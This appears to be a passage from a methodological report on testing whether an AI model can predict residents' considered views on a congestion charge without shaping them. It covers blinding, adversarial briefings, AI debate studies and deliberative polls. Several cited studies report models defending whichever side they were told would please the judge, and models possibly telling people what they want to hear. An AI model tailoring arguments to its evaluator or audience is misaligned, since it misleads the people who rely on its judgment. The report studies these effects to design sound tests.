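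Petroff and colleagues advise against offering "don't know" as an answer, because its use depends heavily on how staff ask. At two hospitals in the same heart trial, 29% and 72% of patients chose it. The council can instead make residents choose an author and then state their confidence, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. With equal groups, a simple index of 0.14 means 57% of guesses are correct. The confidence ratings help show whether most residents have a slight suspicion or a few are sure of the answer. These ratings need checking against accuracy, because people can misjudge how well they recognize AI writing. The 254 Czech speakers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) began with mistaken ideas about what it looks like, and immediate feedback improved both their accuracy and how well their confidence matched it.

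The best time to ask residents who they think wrote the briefing is just after their final answer, since asking earlier would make them think about the author while they reflect. But residents who liked the briefing's conclusion may then be more likely to guess that a person wrote it. To check for this, the council could have a separate group read the briefings and guess the author without giving an opinion on the charge.

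If blinding partly fails, removing everyone who guessed correctly would leave two groups that are no longer comparable. It is better to keep everyone and estimate the bias, which is roughly the difference in beliefs multiplied by the effect of holding them. With an index of 0.14 and the label effect of −4 points from the first table, the bias is about −0.6 points, which is small compared with a text effect of 20. This estimate assumes that working out the author from the text affects a resident about as much as reading a label does.

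### When style gives the author away

Most people can't recognise AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was 50% to 52%. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants couldn't reliably distinguish AI-written news articles from human-written ones.

Frequent chatbot users are much better at recognizing AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five frequent users judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Paraphrasing the AI text to disguise its origin didn't prevent this. The models tested are now old, so accuracy may differ for newer ones, but removing the label may not be enough to blind participants who use chatbots every day. The council should ask residents how often they use AI and report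 the blinding index separately for frequent users.

Content can also make readers suspect AI. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 198 American parents read either excerpts from real comments on redrawing school zones or stories that AI wrote from such comments. The share who suspected AI was 28% for the excerpts and between 33% and 48% for the three kinds of AI story, which gives a simple index between 0.05 and 0.20.

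A human editor could put both briefings into the same house style, with the same headings, sentence length and punctuation, but should leave the choice and order of arguments alone.

Blinding a live conversation is much harder, as the 98% in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's unlabelled group suggests. The council would have to slow the model down and shorten its replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their debates, so it would be testing a restricted version of the model. If it wants to test the ordinary chatbot, it should accept that residents will know they are talking to one and measure the effect of that knowledge separately.

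### Blinding the people who run the trial

A moderator who knows which briefing a group has read may unintentionally steer its discussion, much as Rosenthal's experimenters influenced their participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr dealt with a similar problem by never sending the server a participant's group, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it. A human moderator is harder to blind, because residents will quote what they have read. In one older trial of a drug for alcoholism, treatment coordinators guessed correctly for 206 of the 355 patients on the drug and wrongly for 54, a Bang index of 0.43. The council could have residents reflect alone, or it could use moderators who haven't read either briefing and ask them to guess the author too.

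Coders who decide whether a written answer counts as support should get the answers in random order, with group names and any quotations from the briefing removed. Two coders can score each answer independently, and the council can check whether the coders disagree more often in one group.

Analysts should see the groups only as "A" and "B" until they have decided which residents to exclude and how to handle missing answers. Ballot and colleagues' 87 exclusions show how much the choice of whom to exclude can matter. If the analysts know which group read the model's briefing, they may find it easier to justify exclusions that produce the result they expect.

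### What blinding leaves in place

If the two groups have the same beliefs about the author, neither deference to AI nor distrust of it can explain a difference between them. The difference must come from the briefings, and blinding doesn't reduce it. A briefing that spends a page on air quality and one line on shopkeepers' losses will influence readers who don't know a model wrote it. They may be easier to influence, since they can't allow for a bias they might otherwise have suspected.

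In ordinary use, though, residents usually know when they are consulting a model. In the example at the start of this section, the text effect averages 20 points, but the difference under true labels is only 16 because some residents distrust AI. If residents deferred to AI instead, the difference under true labels would be more than 20. A council that wants to know how its service will affect people should add a group that reads the model's briefing labelled as the model's, and keep the blinded groups to measure the influence of the content.

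## Briefings written by opposing sides

A briefing can still leave out facts when its author's name is hidden, and a human author may omit as much as a model does. An *adversarial briefing* is a pair of texts by parties that want opposite conclusions and can answer each other. If campaigners for the congestion charge leave out the shopkeepers' losses, the shopkeepers will describe them, so no single author controls what residents read.

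An adversarial briefing can help the council interpret its 14 points of content influence, the gap between a hit rate of 80% among the model's readers and 66% among the human author's. Suppose a third group reads an adversarial briefing and the same sealed predictions match 78% of them. If support for the charge is also close to its level among the model's readers, the human briefing probably lacked something, because advocates who could challenge each other's claims led residents to conclusions similar to those of the model's readers. If the hit rate is 67%, the model's briefing differs from the other two, and the council should look for arguments in it that neither side used, or that one side used and the other rebutted.

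The persistence baseline may be higher in this group than in the others, because opposing arguments can cancel each other out and leave more people with their initial opinion.

### Setting up the exchange

The council needs opponents who really disagree, such as a clean-air campaign and a shopkeepers' association. Someone hired to argue a side may stop at the obvious arguments, although a bonus for each resident they persuade would help. The model under test takes no part in the exchange, and neither side sees its predictions.

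Both sides get the same page limit, deadline and research budget. They exchange drafts, revise their own, and then each write a rebuttal of, say, 200 words. They should submit the rebuttals at the same time, since otherwise the side that submits second can respond to a text that its opponent can no longer change. A coin toss determines which side each resident reads first.

Debates between language models show why it matters when each side writes its briefing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In one format, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying in the same round. The second debater won significantly more than half the time in all but one pairing. It had two advantages, since it could see the argument it had to answer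 and the judge read its reply last. Simultaneous submission removes the first advantage, and randomising the order in which the judge reads the arguments balances the second.

### Two parties, or one author in two roles

Recruiting real opponents is slow, so a council may have two models write the opposing texts, or one model write both. Using one model is the weakest option because the same author still selects all the arguments. A model that is biased towards the charge might produce six good arguments for it and only three against, where a real shopkeeper would have kept looking for a fourth. Its rebuttal for the shopkeepers might then attack only minor points. The result may be worse than an ordinary briefing, since residents who see two opposing texts may assume that someone has tested each of them.

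Models from different developers are a better choice for writing the opposing briefings than two copies of one model. Telling the copies to defeat each other encourages each to search harder, but they still have the same opinions.

The council should also assign the sides itself. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, models often chose to defend the position they had been told would suit the judge's personality, even when it conflicted with their usual answer. They rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. The council should therefore withhold the residents' initial opinions from any models that write the briefings.

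### When opposing arguments cancel

Political scientists have studied how people respond to competing *frames*, which are messages that emphasise different considerations on the same issue. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested this with a proposal to limit urban growth, among other issues. They first had people rate how persuasive various arguments were. People rated preserving open space as a strong argument for the proposal, its economic cost as a strong argument against it, and doubts about voters' competence to decide the matter as a weak argument against it. Other participants then read these arguments alone or in combination.

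Competition between frames changed their effect but did not eliminate it. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled each other out. A strong frame outweighed a weak one even when participants read the weak one twice, and in some cases the weak frame backfired.

For the council, this means an adversarial briefing is neutral only if the two cases are equally strong. Some of the difference in strength should count, because one side may have better reasons. But strength here means how persuasive people found an argument, so a frightening or misleading argument can also be strong, and a skilled advocate can make a poor case look better than it is.

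### Debate compared with a single adviser

AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person judges which is right. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct about half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate and a single adviser as aids to judging 121 claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. They judged claims as true or false before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which played either the debaters or the adviser. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

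| Participants | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate did better than consultancy overall, but the sceptics' final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher after debate, a difference that was not significant. Each person also judged several claims, so the sessions provide less information than the same number of sessions with different people would.

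The averages for consultancy combine two opposite effects. Rahman and colleagues also broke down the results by whether the adviser was right, and their figures imply that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% with a correct adviser and fell from 61% to 37% with an incorrect one. The adviser's side changed final accuracy by about 47 points. Accuracy after debate was 70%, between the two, so debate limits the harm from an incorrect adviser but also reduces the benefit of a correct one. On these figures, a single adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would have left people better informed than the debates did, assuming that they trusted it to the same extent.

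That may help explain why *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no overall benefit from showing people both sides. In the study, 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from an older OpenAI model. They knew the model was usually right. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before questioning it. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other participants and 75% for the model alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved.

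The arguments reduced deference to the model. On average, someone who began at 50% confidence in the model's answer would have ended at 74% after reading both sides, compared with 83% otherwise. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both sides were also more accurate on questions the model got wrong. This study is the closest test of one model arguing both sides, and it suggests that the method reduces the model's influence but doesn't eliminate it. But participants also chatted freely with the model after reading the arguments, so some of the remaining influence may have come from the chat.

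A more recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The model argued both sides of little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The study had 507 human participants in five conditions. Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

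The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement could have come from unsure people guessing again. The two groups' final scores also differ by only 9 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people per condition. The study is therefore better evidence that people improve after a debate than that debate works better than consultancy.

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not quite significant), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So a council can't find out how residents will respond to an adversarial briefing by testing it on simulated residents.

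All three studies used questions with correct answers. They can therefore show whether people resist misleading advice, but not whether debate leads people to the right view on a matter of values like the congestion charge, where nobody has a correct answer to check against. The finding that carries over is that a misleading author has less effect when an opponent can reply, though some effect remains. Among Rahman and colleagues' mainstream participants, debate changed a correct initial answer to a wrong one 13% of the time, compared with 36% for consultancy.

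### Separating the better advocate from the better case

If 62% of residents support the charge after reading both sides, the campaigners may have had the better case or the better writer. The council can estimate the gap in skill by having the authors swap sides. Call the authors X and Y. Let μ be the support that two equally skilled authors would produce, and δ the number of points that X's greater skill adds to whichever side X is arguing. Then:

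- X for the charge, Y against: support = μ + δ
- Y for the charge, X against: support = μ − δ

Suppose these figures are 62% and 50%. Their average is μ = 56%, and half their difference is δ = 6 points. The council would report 56% as the result, with a warning that the choice of advocates could have moved it 6 points either way.

This assumes that X argues both sides equally well, but people may write better when they believe what they are writing. Suppose a writer's belief adds 5 points to the side they argue. If X favours the charge and Y opposes it, both sides gain 5 points when the writers argue their own views and neither does when they swap, so belief gives neither side an advantage in either pairing. If both writers favour the charge, the side arguing for it always has the extra 5 points.

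| Authors' own views | X for, Y against | Y for, X against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X favours the charge, Y opposes it | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| Both favour the charge | 67% | 55% | 61% |

The estimated skill gap is 6 points in both rows, but the average in the second row is 5 points too high. Swapping sides therefore can't correct for an opinion that both authors share, which is a particular problem when the authors are language models. The council can estimate the size of this bias by comparing results from agreeing and disagreeing pairs of authors, which differ by 5 points here.

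Models may argue better for the side they already favour, but this is uncertain. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues asked each model for its view of a dilemma five times and dropped dilemmas where any model's answer changed when they reworded the question. Each of the four models then argued both sides and was more persuasive on the side it had favoured beforehand.

But the judge was also a language model. In the debates with simultaneous arguments, it picked the same side of a given dilemma about 85% of the time on average, whoever argued it. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, their favoured side would have won even if they had argued it no better. GPT-5-chat's ratings of individual arguments support this explanation. Without being told what the models believed, it rated the arguments that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. The council needs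 human readers to find out how much conviction matters, since residents may not share the models' opinions.

The experiments show that debating skill can differ greatly between models. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates, although it argued each side equally often. A briefing in which o3 argued for the charge and a weaker model argued against it would look adversarial but might be badly lopsided.

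Real opponents are harder to swap between sides, since a shopkeepers' association is unlikely to write its best case for a charge it opposes. The council could instead recruit several authors from each camp and pair them at random, which averages out individual differences in skill. If one camp can afford better writers throughout, the council could hire professional debaters for a separate group and have them swap sides.

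### What neither side mentions

Opponents correct each other only when they have something to gain from it. Suppose the official forecast is that the charge will cut traffic by 20%. The campaigners cite it as proof that the air will be cleaner, and the shopkeepers as proof that they will lose customers. If the true figure is closer to 5%, neither side has much reason to say so, and residents will base their considered judgment on an estimate that is far too high.

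There is little direct evidence on how often debaters share a false premise. The nearest result in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study concerns judges. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, the experimenters gave most of the judges the same false belief. Majority voting preserved the error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't help. Adding more briefing writers who share a mistaken assumption probably wouldn't help either.

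Fact-checkers of an adversarial briefing should give the claims both sides accept at least as much attention as the disputed ones. They naturally concentrate on the disputed claims, but nobody else will check the accepted ones. The council could ask each side to list the factual claims it accepts from the other, then give that list to an independent checker. It could also invite a third party with a different interest. For example, a taxpayers' group that thinks the charge will achieve nothing would have a strong reason to challenge the 20% forecast.

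The same group shows that the question may have more than two sides. Some residents may want a smaller charge, an exemption for disabled drivers, or more bus lanes instead. If the council allows only a case for and a case against, readers may never think of these options. A separate text for each option solves that problem but makes the briefing longer. It also raises the number of possible orders, from 2 with two texts to 6 with three and 24 with four. The council doesn't need to use all 24, because four orders are enough for each text to appear once in every position.

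Someone still has to decide which options deserve a text. If the council asks the model under test to list them, the model influences the briefing before any advocate starts writing. An open call for submissions avoids this, although well-organised groups are more likely to answer it.

### Reading one side, then the other

In the version described so far, residents read both sides before answering. In the *crossover* version, they read one side, answer, read the other side, and answer again. Half start with the case for the charge and half with the case against. The name comes from drug trials in which each patient takes two treatments in turn. Those trials usually leave a gap between treatments so that the first can wear off, but here the council also wants to measure the lasting effect of the first text.

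Suppose that half of each group supports the charge at the start, and that support then changes as follows:

| Order | Before reading | After the first text | After both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 50% | 68% | 44% |
| Against, then for | 50% | 34% | 58% |

The middle column is a small consultancy experiment, because each resident has heard only one side at that point. The results differ by 34 points depending on which side they heard. After the second text the gap is 14 points, so hearing the other side removed more than half the effect of a one-sided briefing.

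Both groups have now read the same words, so the final gap should be zero if residents were simply weighing up the arguments. Instead, where they end up depends on the order in which they read the texts. Here the last text has the greater effect, which psychologists call *recency*, while a greater effect from the first text is called *primacy*.

Either the first or the last message can have more influence. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman gave people competing messages at different times. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who processed the messages more deliberately had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read first. A final gap of zero therefore doesn't prove that order is irrelevant, since some residents might be swayed more by the first briefing and others by the last,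 and the two effects might cancel out. The council should also compare the two orders separately within groups, such as residents who began with firm opinions and those who were undecided.

Answering after the first text could itself create primacy if residents feel bound to defend what they have just said. To check this, the council can have another group read both texts in the same two orders but answer only at the end. If the gap differs in this group, the extra question affected the result.

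A coin toss assigned residents to the two groups, so the groups are similar, and the 14-point gap in support means that the final view of at least 14% of residents must depend on the order of the briefings. A model that makes one prediction for each of these residents can be right in only one of the two orders. Its average hit rate across both orders therefore can't exceed 93%, even if it predicts everyone else correctly. The true limit may be lower, because order may also affect people in opposite directions without changing the totals.

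There may be no single considered view for the model to predict, because the order in which residents read the briefings is part of the process that defines considered endorsement. The council can fix one order in advance, but then it should describe the result as what residents endorse after reading the briefings in that order. It can also ask the model for a conditional forecast for each order.

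A better first step is to see whether more reflection closes the gap. The council could let residents keep both texts, reread them and answer again a week later. If support is then 51% in one group and 52% in the other, the order no longer makes much difference to the overall result, and it is reasonable to speak of one considered level of support. If the figures are still 44% and 58%, the council should not let the forecaster choose the order. A model that wrote neither text and knew nothing about the residents could predict support or opposition at random, half the time each, and then show the predicted side's text second. It would be right about 57% of the time.

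## Testing against reflection the model had no part in

A model can influence an adversarial briefing without writing any of it. The shopkeepers' association may get its statistics from a chatbot, or the council may ask one which campaigners to invite. Ruling this out requires a *held-out source*, which is information or a reflection process that the model under test did not write, select or summarise. Experiments can vary in how much they hold out.

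The weakest version of this test gives residents documents that the model did not write. If the council has the model pick ten newspaper articles about the charge from an archive, the model can still favour the charge through its choice of articles. Having a librarian pick the articles, and sealing the model's predictions before it sees them, is safer. Letting the model read the articles first wouldn't influence the residents, but it would then be predicting the effect of those ten articles. A prediction made without seeing them has to hold for whatever a competent librarian might choose, which is closer to predicting what people think once they are informed.

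In the strongest version, people run the whole reflection process without the model. They write the questions, choose the documents, moderate the discussions and record the answers. This is expensive, but researchers were running such processes long before chatbots existed.

### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. According to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, more than 150 have been held, and the changes in opinion represent what the public would conclude if people could become more informed and engaged. That is close to considered endorsement, provided the term refers to endorsement reached through this particular process.

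Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe America in One Room, a poll that took place in Dallas in September 2019. It went as follows:

1. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters. Before seeing any material, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10.
2. They received briefings with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked the text.
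3. Over a long weekend they discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13, staying in the same group throughout.
4. Between discussions, they put questions that their groups had agreed on to panels of competing experts.
5. Before leaving, they answered the original questions again in confidence. Nobody asked them to reach a consensus.

A control group of 844 people answered both surveys but received no briefings and took part in no discussions.

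To test foresight, the council would seal the model's predictions after the initial survey and score them against the final one. Deliberation can change opinions a great deal, so a model could beat the baseline of predicting no change. In a London poll in 2010, for example, support for making officials fully disclose their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%.

The council should also check whether the model beats a harder baseline, a forecast that everyone will change as similar people in the control group did. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports two large online polls in which the control groups' opinions became less spread out even though they had only answered the survey twice. A model could therefore be partly right by predicting that people with extreme opinions will moderate them, even if it couldn't predict the effects of deliberation.

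Someone has to choose what goes into the briefings for a deliberative poll. The 47 proposals in Dallas came from presidential candidates and other policy makers, so participants never considered ideas that nobody was campaigning for. *DeliberationBench*, which uses deliberative polls as its standard, acknowledges that nobody can curate such material from a "view from nowhere". A committee that favoured the congestion charge could sway residents as much as a biased model could. The poll would still be a fair test of foresight, which requires only that the predictor had no effect on the reflection. But if the model's predictions failed, the committee's choices might be the reason. The council could check by having two committees prepare separate briefings and randomly assigning one briefing to each discussion group.

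### Simulated participants against real ones

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used the Dallas data to test whether models can predict how deliberation changes people. They gave five models descriptions of participants based on 13 attributes, such as age, state and party, and had the models answer the survey in character, once without a briefing and once with one. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash simulated all 526 participants, and the other three simulated 100 each. The table gives the average change, on a scale from 0 to 10, in agreement with five statements about political opponents, such as that they "just don't know enough". A negative number is meant to indicate less hostility.

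| | Average change |
|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

The human participants gave their final answers in 2019, years before any of these models existed, so the models can't have influenced them. Any success would have been due to prediction or memory.

However, the human figure needs a correction. One of the five statements, that opponents have good reasons for their views, is favourable. Human agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which the average of −0.21 counts as an increase in hostility. Reversing that item's sign gives a change of about −0.62 for humans, +0.53 for GPT-5.1 and −1.31 for Gemini. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction, but Gemini's change is only about twice the human one, instead of more than six times. On a separate measure,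 reported in NORC's *America in One Room*, positive feelings towards the other party rose by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

The Dallas data were public before the models were trained, so their training data could have included the results. Leaked results would normally make a forecaster look better than it is, so the possible leak is no reason to doubt that these models did badly.

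A more serious problem, which Wali and Tayyab acknowledge, is that the people deliberated face to face for a weekend, while the simulated participants only read a text. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls that separated information from deliberation, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. The right human figure for a text-only simulation may therefore be near zero, which would make DeepSeek V3 the most accurate of the five. That accuracy would mean little, because 97% of its answers on these items changed by less than one point, and the briefing may simply have had no effect on them.

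Another of Wali and Tayyab's experiments casts doubt on what the simulations measure. They replaced the political briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, and hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. They conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's increase in hostility. That may be right, but the result also suggests that any long text in the prompt could cause more than half of Gemini's original change.

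The models had no information about anyone's initial opinions, ran without step-by-step reasoning, and have since been superseded. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6-sol and five other models, most of them also more recent, again without reasoning. The researchers used a 2017 South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors and built the simulated participants from the initial survey records of 498 real people. Even so, the simulations failed to reproduce either the panel's initial opinions or how they changed.

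Another experiment by Jang and colleagues helps explain why. They had simulated citizens debate policy questions in groups of six for three rounds, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. When they reran the debates without letting participants see what the others had written, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as before in five of the six models. A simulation in which discussion makes so little difference is unlikely to predict how discussion will affect real people.

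In both studies, the models played the participants. Asking a model directly for a forecast might work better, as it may have in Vivalt's study of economics experiments. The two studies are therefore stronger evidence against forecasting by simulating deliberation than against models' foresight in general.

### Does the model's influence resemble deliberation?

*DeliberationBench* also uses deliberative polls, but for a different purpose. In a randomised experiment, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals before and after chatting with one of six models. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the control group discussed travel. The 65 proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, so the changes in opinion could be compared with those in the polls, proposal by proposal.

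Where deliberation had raised support for a proposal, discussing it with a model tended to raise support too. The association was significant for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and for those from a poll about AI chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no evidence of it (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so neither answering the survey twice nor using a chatbot explains it.

This is evidence only about influence, because no model predicted anything. Suppose that support for the congestion charge rises from 50% to 60% in a deliberative poll and from 50% to 61% among people who discuss it with a model. The model's effect is close to that of deliberation, but the same model might have predicted that deliberation would reduce support. Another model might predict the 60% exactly and still raise support among its own users to 80%. The council therefore has to test foresight and influence separately.

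Similar average shifts can also hide different effects on disagreement. In the original polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points on the 0–10 scale, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points. In the chats, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points, and the partisan gap did not change significantly. The rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so the firmer conclusion is that the chats did not reduce disagreement as deliberation had. *DeliberationBench* suggests that models may tell people what they want to hear more than human opponents do, although it did not test this.

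The six models, each from a different company, had similar effects on opinion. No difference between them was significant once the analysis allowed for the number of topics tested. But each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people on average, so the experiment could have missed sizeable differences. Until larger studies find such differences, the council shouldn't treat a second company's model as a held-out source or have it write the comparison briefing.

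### Guided and unguided reflection

A model can also influence people without giving them information, by asking questions that direct their attention. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which 1,173 Americans read a neutral introduction to a policy and gave their opinion. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot that asked reflective questions, some followed written instructions to reflect alone, and some watched an unrelated video. The written instructions covered the same exercises as the chatbot, such as separating facts from assumptions and imagining an opponent's reasoning. Everyone then gave their opinion again, discussed the policy in groups of three and gave a final opinion.

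| | Changed their rating before the discussion | Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | Average total change by the end (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-guided reflection | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.73 |
| Self-guided reflection | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| No reflection | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.79 |

The self-guided group makes it possible to split the 12.7-point gap between 30.1% and 17.4% into 5.6 points for reflecting at all and 7.1 points for having the chatbot as a guide. Without that group, the chatbot would have seemed responsible for the whole gap. For switches of position, the split is 1.0 and 6.4 points, so most of the additional switching was associated with the chatbot.

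By the end, the three groups had changed by about the same amount in the same direction. Li and colleagues take this to suggest that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. That is plausible, since it had instructions to stay neutral and keep its replies to two or three sentences. But equal averages don't show that the same kinds of people changed their minds in each group, and the group discussion may have outweighed any effect the chatbot had. The opinions people gave before the discussion better represent a resident who consults a chatbot and then votes without discussing the charge with anyone.

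The trial mainly measured the quality of the discussions, and nobody predicted the participants' final opinions. A foresight trial could use the same three groups and score one set of sealed predictions in each. If the model were right about 75% of people it had guided and 66% of those who reflected alone, its questions would probably have contributed to its accuracy.

A self-guided group is cheap to run, but the way its members reflect can affect what they endorse. In Li and colleagues' trial, writing alone left people with slightly more extreme positions than watching the video did. The council should therefore describe the outcome as what residents endorse after writing alone. A person should also write the instructions, because a model that chose the questions would help shape the reflection.

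### When a prognosis decides the treatment

This problem is more dangerous in medicine, where doctors use predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the terminal cancer patients it expects to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients who benefited from it.

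Suppose equal numbers of patients have slow and fast tumours, and that when everyone got radiotherapy, 50% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survived for six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast group falls to 20%. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model's score on this measure rises from 0.55 to 0.66 because its use has shortened patients' lives.

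Conversely, if doctors use a model to identify people at risk of a heart attack and then prevent the heart attacks, its predictions will look less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in a simple setting, that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it has not changed any outcomes. A good record in use is therefore not evidence that the predictions helped anyone.

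The errors can be impossible to see. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect a very poor recovery and take him off life support with his family's agreement, and he dies. If the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 38 experts reviewed the records of 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, and judged that 913 of them had some chance of recovery. These are opinions about what might have happened, so they can't show how many patients would have recovered, but they suggest the problem is common.

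One response is to study patients who stayed on life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 coma patients in Germany whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. No patient with two or more unfavourable test results within 14 days had a good outcome after a year. This is reassuring about the tests, but the doctors and families knew the results and could still act on them later. The sample was also not random, because the study excluded patients who came off life support early. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* points to places where cultural, legal or religious reasons rule out withdrawing treatment, which limits the bias further.

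The equivalent for the council would be residents who choose not to consult AI about the charge. They are easy to find, but they may be older or more sceptical of technology than other residents, so a difference in hit rates might reflect those traits rather than the AI's influence.

### Keeping a holdout group

A *holdout group* is a part of the population for whom nobody uses the prediction. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes this for medical risk scores, which hospitals need to update as patients and treatments change. If a score flags certain patients as high-risk and their doctors treat them successfully, a new score trained on those records would rate such patients as low-risk, and doctors might stop treating them. Training the new score on the holdout group avoids this mistake.

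Hospitals have to create the holdout group deliberately. They can't use untreated patients who had a score, because the score may be why their doctors didn't treat them. Similarly, residents who received the model's briefing and threw it away are not a holdout group, because they may have read enough to dislike it.

A small held-out group gives imprecise results, while a large one denies more people the benefit of the prediction. If the true hit rate is 66%, holding out 400 residents would give a margin of error of about 4.6 points. Halving that would take 1,600 residents, which is still only 1.6% of a city of 100,000. Most of the cost is in the reflection process, since a weekend of moderated discussion for 1,600 people costs far more than sending them a leaflet.

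*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* grants that using a holdout group appears "ethically tenuous", because its members may get worse care for the benefit of others. It defends the practice on the grounds that a holdout group confines the harm from inaccurate predictions to its members, while the alternatives make the score inaccurate for everyone. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) concludes that whether this is acceptable depends on the setting. Withholding a score must not expose patients to unacceptable harm, and it must respect autonomy and justice. But never updating a score, or updating it on distorted data, can also harm patients.

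The ethical problem is much smaller for the council. Held-out residents can still get a good briefing from a human author, and the council can give them the model's briefing after their final answer. It should tell everyone in advance that different groups will get different material. It should draw the holdout group at random from the whole city, since otherwise one district might go without a useful service. If the model's briefings are clearly better, the council should make the holdout group no larger, and keep it no longer, than it needs to check the predictions.

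### Old polls and everyday AI use

Nobody in the 2019 poll could have asked ChatGPT about the proposals, as it did not exist yet. Today, residents in a holdout group can consult a chatbot at home, and so can the experts who brief them. If a share s of the group does so, and the chatbot affects them as much as the model's briefing would, the measured hit rate becomes

66% + s × 14 points

where 66% and 14 points are the true held-out hit rate and the content influence from the original example. If a quarter of the group uses a chatbot, the measured rate is 69.5%. With a baseline of 60%, the model appears to have 9.5 points of foresight instead of 6, while its measured content influence falls from 14 points to 10.5. A chatbot from another company could have nearly the same effect if models influence people as similarly as *DeliberationBench* suggests.

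The council could limit this by holding the whole process in one supervised session without phones. For a longer process, the council can ask residents afterwards whether they used AI and for what. As with residents who guess who wrote their briefing, it is better to keep everyone in the analysis and report how much the result would change under different assumptions about s.

Even a supervised session can't remove the model's influence from before the trial. A resident may already support the charge because of a conversation with the model last year. The council will record that support as an initial opinion, and the model may correctly predict that the resident will keep it. Keeping the model out of the session therefore measures its foresight about people as they are now, some of whom it has already influenced.

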